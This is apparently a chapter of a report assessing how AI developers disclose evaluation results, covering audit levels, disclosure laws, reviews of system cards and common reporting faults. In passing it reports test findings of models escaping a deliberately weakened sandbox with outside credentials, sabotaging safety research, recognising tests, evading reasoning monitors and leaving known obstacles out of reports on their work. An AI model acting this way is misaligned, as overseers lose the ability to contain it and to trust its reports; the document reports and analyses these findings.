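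An audit goes further than a test because the auditor also examines the developer's own evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible.

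The honesty row shows the difference between the levels. An auditor who relies on the company might check the arithmetic on the 60 flags and the 300 extra summaries. With deeper access, she could draw her own 300 summaries from the logs, have her own staff read them, and confirm that the company hadn't run the test four times and reported the best result. She could do this on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, then publish a report with customers' details removed.

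A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before taking jobs with companies they have audited. Auditors can also make it harder for a developer to quote only the favourable parts of a report by publishing it independently, as SecureBio has done with some of its pre-release reports.

The companies are more cautious about outside assessment than Brundage and colleagues, who want it to become routine. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says it can complement internal assessments "where appropriate" and may help confirm safety claims. For a code model, the need for outside assessment could depend on what the developer claims. A developer that only publishes rates could begin with random transcripts and a file of results. A developer that calls its model trustworthy enough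 to work unsupervised on customers' data should have an auditor check the evidence.

### What the law requires

Laws on advanced AI now require some reporting, but they mostly concern catastrophic risks, not problems such as a model writing an insecure login page for a shop.

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce systemic risks. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. The code's Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. External validity means that the results hold under real conditions. The Future of Life Institute's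 *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says that signatories must also use state-of-the-art elicitation, which means trying hard to bring out everything the model can do, for example with better prompts, more tools and more computing time.

These standards are demanding, but they serve a different purpose from the specimen. Elicitation shows how much damage a capable attacker could do with the model, whereas the maintainer of a shop wants to know how often the model fails under default settings. The audience also differs, since the full report under the code goes to the EU's AI Office and the public gets only a summary, where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a hypothetical developer might write its policy on catastrophic risks, has separate headings for the contents of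 model reports, updates to them and independent outside assessors.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish more. Developers of the largest models must publish a report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. The law defines catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

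New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

None of these three laws would require Larch 2's developer to publish the 5.0% in its security row, or to give a sample size or confidence interval for it. The closest requirement is in California, where a large developer that assessed whether its model could carry out a catastrophic cyberattack would have to summarise the result, but could do so in words. The requirements in Illinois depend on SB 315, which a developer would have to check separately. Developers therefore publish rates like those in the specimen mostly by choice, although general rules against misleading advertising still apply to their claims.

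## Judging the reports that developers publish now

Several groups have systematically reviewed what developers publish. They agree that developers omit much of what readers need to check a result, but it is less clear whether reporting is getting better or worse.

### Results that outsiders can't repeat

The most careful of these reviews, by Reed and colleagues, covers only tests of biological and chemical knowledge. They used the STREAM checklist to score three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, and a third then helped them settle their disagreements. The companies could object before publication.

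Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, and another 8 were partly met by at least one. No report met the other 7, which included printing an example question, describing in full how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what result would have changed the conclusion.

Individual reports did much worse than the three combined. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The reports also omitted different details. On versions of the same virology test, only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. A developer can't easily argue that a detail is impractical to publish when a competitor has published it for nearly the same test.

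A missing comparison can hide the main result. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and came close on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. The Opus 4 report had a different weakness. One of its tests was a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and the report gave no example. A model that got half of them right would have a 95% interval of about plus or minus 17 points.

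These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, and they are now about 18 months old. The review also doesn't cover any test of code.

Evaluation Cards, the website that collects published results, covers far more results in less detail. Reuel and colleagues applied it to 101,843 results, according to their abstract, and scored each benchmark's documentation against a list of 28 fields. The median benchmark had about three of the fields (10.7%). None of the benchmarks linked to a plan registered before the test.

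Two of their findings matter especially for code models. First, no record from an agent benchmark included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run, even though changing the computing resources alone moved one Claude model's score on Terminal-Bench by 6 points. Second, for the 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outsider reported, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' records contained none.

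The second figure probably makes developers look worse than they are. Reuel and colleagues largely collect results with programs that read evaluation logs and leaderboards, so a setting in a footnote on page 180 of a system card may count as missing. Still, a reader who has to search 200 pages for each setting can't easily compare many models.

Even a full description of a test doesn't always let outsiders repeat it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a review by a Norwegian research institute, which compared Anthropic's June 2026 card with four of its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because some depend on internal test software or very large computing budgets and others on configurations that customers can't get.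 They found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and judged that Anthropic gives more information than those companies about contamination and competitors' models.

A configuration that isn't for sale is a more serious obstacle than a large computing budget. A government laboratory could pay for the computing, but nobody outside the company can repeat a test on a configuration the company doesn't sell. The result also doesn't describe what customers receive. Developers should clearly label results from such configurations wherever they appear, including in the launch announcement.

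### Claims without much evidence

A long report can still give little support for its claims. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule used a three-point scale to rate the support for 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports by HELM, a project that runs many benchmarks on many models. Of these claims, 38.1% were well supported, about 42% fell in between and 20.1% had no support. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported.

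The published interval for the 38.1% figure runs from 33.5% to 42.8%, which is almost what 412 independent claims would give. But the claims come from 92 documents, an average of about 4.5 per document, and claims in the same document are probably correlated because careful developers support more of their claims than careless ones do. If that correlation were 0.3, the interval would widen to roughly 31% to 45%. The conclusion would still hold, because the whole interval would be below half.

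*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reports more favourable results for the largest developers because it applies an easier test. Three language models searched public documents on 50 models, labelled each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and settled disagreements by majority vote. The leading companies scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. These scores measure whether a developer has written about a topic, which is much easier than giving a rate with a sample size. All three judges may also make the same mistake, which a majority vote wouldn't correct.

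In this study, the models' documentation was weakest on deception, where it lost 148 of 200 possible points (4 for each of 50 models). It lost 124 of 200 on hallucination, or stating invented facts. A maintainer who relies on an agent's summary needs evidence about both. Her other concerns are missing from the checklist, which has an item for cyber risk but none for flaws in the code a model writes.

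### System cards for models, but rarely for agents

A model card describes only part of what the shop's maintainer uses, since she also relies on the harness. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes the AI Agent Index, which recorded what developers had disclosed about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. Staufer, who also led the work on audit cards, led this update. The researchers used public information and wrote to the developers.

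Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and the coding agents OpenAI Codex and Claude Code. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no data from outside tests for 23. Thirteen agents had what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed no safety evaluation of the agent itself for nine of them.

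The index has 45 fields per agent, or 1,350 in all, and the researchers found no public information for 198 of them (15%). Developers readily fill in the fields on what an agent can do, so the gaps are mostly elsewhere. Among fields about safety, 43% were empty for chat agents, 63% for business agents and 64% for agents that operate a browser. The overall figure doesn't show this, just as Veracode's 62% average doesn't show the two weaknesses that models rarely avoid.

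A company that builds a coding agent on another developer's model may point buyers to that model's card. This is better than nothing, since the model's honesty and coding ability carry over to some extent, but the model developer's tests can't show whether the company's harness asks for confirmation before the agent deletes a database.

### Is reporting getting worse?

The best-known measure of change over time is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies from 0 to 100 on what they disclose. According to FoxxeLabs' blog post *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026), the average score fell from 58 to 40. The post dates the fall to 2026, but the edition it refers to is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025).

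The average score fell 18 points, from 58 to 40, but the two averages come from different tests of different sets of companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored four of the 13 companies for the first time. The newcomers can't easily explain the whole fall, because if the other nine companies still averaged 58, the newcomers would have scored about zero. The stricter indicators could explain any share of it. To find out how much, the researchers could score the older disclosures again with the new indicators.

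The index also covers training data, computing power and similar topics, so we can learn little about failure rates from its results. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. Both could be right, because a company can disclose less about how it built a model while publishing more tests of it.

### Nine recent results from OpenAI and Anthropic

The table lists results from the last eight months, with the details a reader needs to judge them. The figures for Mythos 5.2 come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). All the results come from two companies, so readers can't use the table to rank those companies against Google or the developers of open-weight models.

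| Result | Sample size | Rates | Can a reader get an interval? | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, replayed coding tasks | 54,218 tasks | Counts for two models | Yes | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, false data labels | 10,000 runs, and 100 for the older model | Counts for two models | Yes, for this one scenario | Apollo Research |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompt injection | 1,810 attacks | Rates at 1, 10 and 15 attempts | Not without the results for each scenario | Gray Swan |
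| GPT-6 Astra, workplace actions | Not in the table of results | Overall and for seven outcomes | Not from the table | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, coding deception | Not in the written description | Only a ratio in the text | Not from the text | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible tasks | Not in the description of the test | In a chart | Yes, printed in the chart | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, sandbox escapes | Over 1,800 scenarios | For five models | Yes | Anthropic |
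| Claude Mythos 5.2, known vulnerabilities | 1,829 vulnerabilities | For two models | Yes | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2, blocked requests | Not stated | Only a percentage change | No | Anthropic |

How results are reported varies more between tests than between companies. The same card can contain one result that a reader can check in a minute and another that she can hardly use.

The sandbox test shows how a sample size helps readers interpret results. Anthropic gave its models tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. The rates for newer models were 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. With 1,800 scenarios, the interval is 2.4% to 4.0% for Mythos 5.2 and 2.6% to 4.2% for Opus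 5.5, so those two are effectively tied. The fall from 39% is far too large to be chance. If many scenarios are variants of one another, all the intervals should be wider, but the comparison with Mythos 5 would hardly change.

Besides chance, part of the improvement could come from the models recognising the test. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

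Evidence about graders is uneven too. OpenAI devotes more than 25 pages of the Astra card to how well monitors catch misbehaviour, which is unusually thorough. But to correct the count of 34 flags from the replayed coding tasks, a reader needs error rates for the monitor that raised them, measured on similar tasks.

The most important gap for the maintainer concerns the code itself. The safety and alignment parts of the Astra card have separate sections on prompt injection, jailbreaks, health advice and obedience to restrictions, but none on security flaws in ordinary generated code, invented packages, or whether the model's stated confidence matches its results. The card for Fable 5.2 has a section on publishing harmful content to package registries, but judging by its title, it concerns an agent that spreads bad packages rather than one that recommends packages nobody has published.

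Buyers can get some of these rates from outsiders. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol's code for working exploits, and Churilov counted the packages that Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented. But outsiders usually publish after a model's release, often when customers are about to replace it, and they rarely test the developer's own coding agent.

### Faults to look for

Readers of these reports will meet the same few faults again and again.

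OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the new model as "more than doubling Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate" on a benchmark of legal assignments, but the text gives neither rate. A law firm therefore can't tell whether the new model is good enough to use. The Astra card likewise reports a fourfold improvement in coding deception without giving the rates.

Relative changes also let a writer choose how large a difference looks. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 known vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. Help Net Security calls this a relative increase of 10.2%, but it is also a gain of 8.3 percentage points and a 44% fall in the share of vulnerabilities missed. Help Net Security printed both rates, so readers can calculate all three figures and choose the one that suits their purpose.

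Anthropic reports that Mythos found bugs for a security firm, and that no other frontier model the firm tested had found one in six of the confirmed ones. Anthropic doesn't give the total, so this could mean 2 bugs out of 12 or 200 out of 1,200. It also doesn't say how many bugs, if any, the other models found that Mythos missed, and a reader would need that number to judge which model to use.

Anthropic's figures for blocked requests have a similar problem because they leave out the original rate. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. If the old model had blocked one task in 10, the new one would block about one in 22, and a maintainer would notice the difference every day. If the old rate had been one in 10,000, she would probably never notice. She also can't tell whether Fable 5.2 judges requests better or is just less cautious, because there is no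 figure for how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. Anthropic does say the safeguards are as robust as before.

**Tests can change between versions.** The September card for GPT-6 Astra has a section called "Coding Deception". OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), replaces it with a section called "Blocker Deception", and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, keeps the new heading. The new name suggests a narrower test of whether a model admits to the obstacles it met. The new test may well be better, since developers have to replace tests that have become too easy or turned out to be flawed.

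Readers may compare the old and new figures as if they came from the same test. If one card reports 4% for coding deception and the next reports 9% for blocker deception, the model could have become more honest, less honest or neither. Running the previous model on the new test gives readers a fair comparison. OpenAI seems to have done so for GPT-6.2, because the card compares how often the new models and GPT-6 Astra left out known obstacles.

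The Simula reviewers give the clearest example of a developer reporting declines beneath a reassuring summary. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 before its release and found that it was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research when given the chance. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injection, and the model handled conversations about self-harm less well. Anthropic included all of this in the card, but according to Simula it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The reviewers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

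This criticism is partly about tone, and readers may disagree about how reassuring a headline is. Simula's own summary also gives the sevenfold increase without the underlying rates, so a reader can't tell from it whether the problem is common or very rare. But the placement of a result matters, because few buyers read 200 pages, and a maintainer who relies on an agent that reads strangers' bug reports would want to know on page one that it has become easier to manipulate. The summary should list every measure that became significantly worse next to those that improved, which would fix most of this.

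Some reports give a verdict without stating the threshold behind it. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms" Claude Opus 5 on almost all its cybersecurity tests. The reader has to search the card to learn what counts as substantial and which tests were the exceptions. The fault is worse when a decision depends on the verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic reports higher scores on biological tests in the newer card and concludes that the model stays below its next threshold, without making clear what score would have crossed it. Reed and colleagues found the same omission in all three reports they examined from spring 2025.

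The blogger thezvi also disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 is below its threshold for AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and thezvi argues that Anthropic therefore couldn't be confident in that conclusion. METR's estimate was for a different internal model of fairly similar ability, so the two statements don't directly contradict each other. If Anthropic had stated the threshold in advance, outsiders could have settled the matter by comparing two numbers.

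### What developers do well

The best current reporting is good enough for other developers to copy. OpenAI published counts from 54,218 replayed tasks, so anyone can calculate the intervals, and Anthropic printed 95% intervals on its chart of impossible tasks. Both companies publish results for older models beside those for the new one, which many academic papers don't do.

Developers also correct their mistakes in public. Anthropic added a dated list of changes to the Fable 5 card two days after publishing it. Most were small, such as fixing a wrong model name on several charts. One changed the effort setting reported as Fable 5's best on a business simulation from "max" to "high", which matters to a customer who would otherwise pay for the higher setting.

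An earlier correction was more serious. The first version of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 stated that the model trained only on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, when its training data also included public test tasks. A chart in the same version showed scores on the public test tasks, so a reader would have assumed that the model had never seen them. Few outsiders could have discovered the error by themselves, but Anthropic disclosed it within the month and replaced the chart with scores on a semi-private set that the model hadn't trained on.

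Developers also let outsiders publish unwelcome results in their cards. Examples include the sevenfold increase for Mythos 5 and Apollo Research's caution about the low rates it found for Astra. The UK institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. An outsider's name in a card proves little by itself, but an adverse finding is good evidence that the developer didn't control what the outsider could report.

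OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 also reports declines better than the documents that the Simula reviewers criticised. Its opening summary, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that both new models more often leave out known obstacles when they report on their work, and that their resistance to jailbreaks had got worse before OpenAI adjusted it. It also states that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, is better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. A maintainer who reads only this summary will learn to check the agent's reports on its work more carefully, but she would still need the rates to decide how much more carefully.

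### Why the gaps remain

Most published explanations for these gaps are researchers' guesses about the developers' motives. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may want to keep dangerous details, test questions or commercially valuable methods secret, and that some may not have thought of the missing items. Mamirov and colleagues point to cost, competition, a lack of coordination between teams and a confusing number of rival standards.

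The amount of work required is a good reason for some omissions but not for others. If two engineers each spent half an hour attacking every one of the 720 changes in the Larch 2 specimen, the security row alone would take 720 hours of work. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September, the update for Sol and Luna on 7 October and the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November, and doing that much manual work three times in eleven weeks would be hard even for a large company. It could reasonably do the full test once or twice a year and, in between, use a validated grader that requires less work. But a developer that has calculated a percentage already has the numerator and the denominator, so it can report both with almost no extra work.

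The large number of standards is also a weak excuse, because a developer can report how many tasks it ran without choosing a standard. Inconsistent formats do make model cards harder to compare. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their collection of cards, 97 of them for usage information alone.

Competition is probably the main reason developers don't publish failure rates, though it doesn't justify withholding them. Suppose one company announces that 5.0% of its agent's working code has an exploitable flaw, and its rival announces nothing. Some buyers will choose the rival, even if its true rate is 9%, so neither company has much reason to publish first. Large customers could change this by asking every supplier for the same few rates before signing a contract and treating a refusal as a bad sign.

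Developers have also had good reasons to put catastrophic risks first. The GPT-6.2 card has long sections on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, which the new laws and the companies' own policies emphasise. A model that helps someone make a weapon could do far more harm than one that writes an insecure password reset page. But insecure pages are much more common than weapons made with a model's help, and a company with the staff to simulate 54,218 coding tasks could have engineers attack a random sample of the resulting code.
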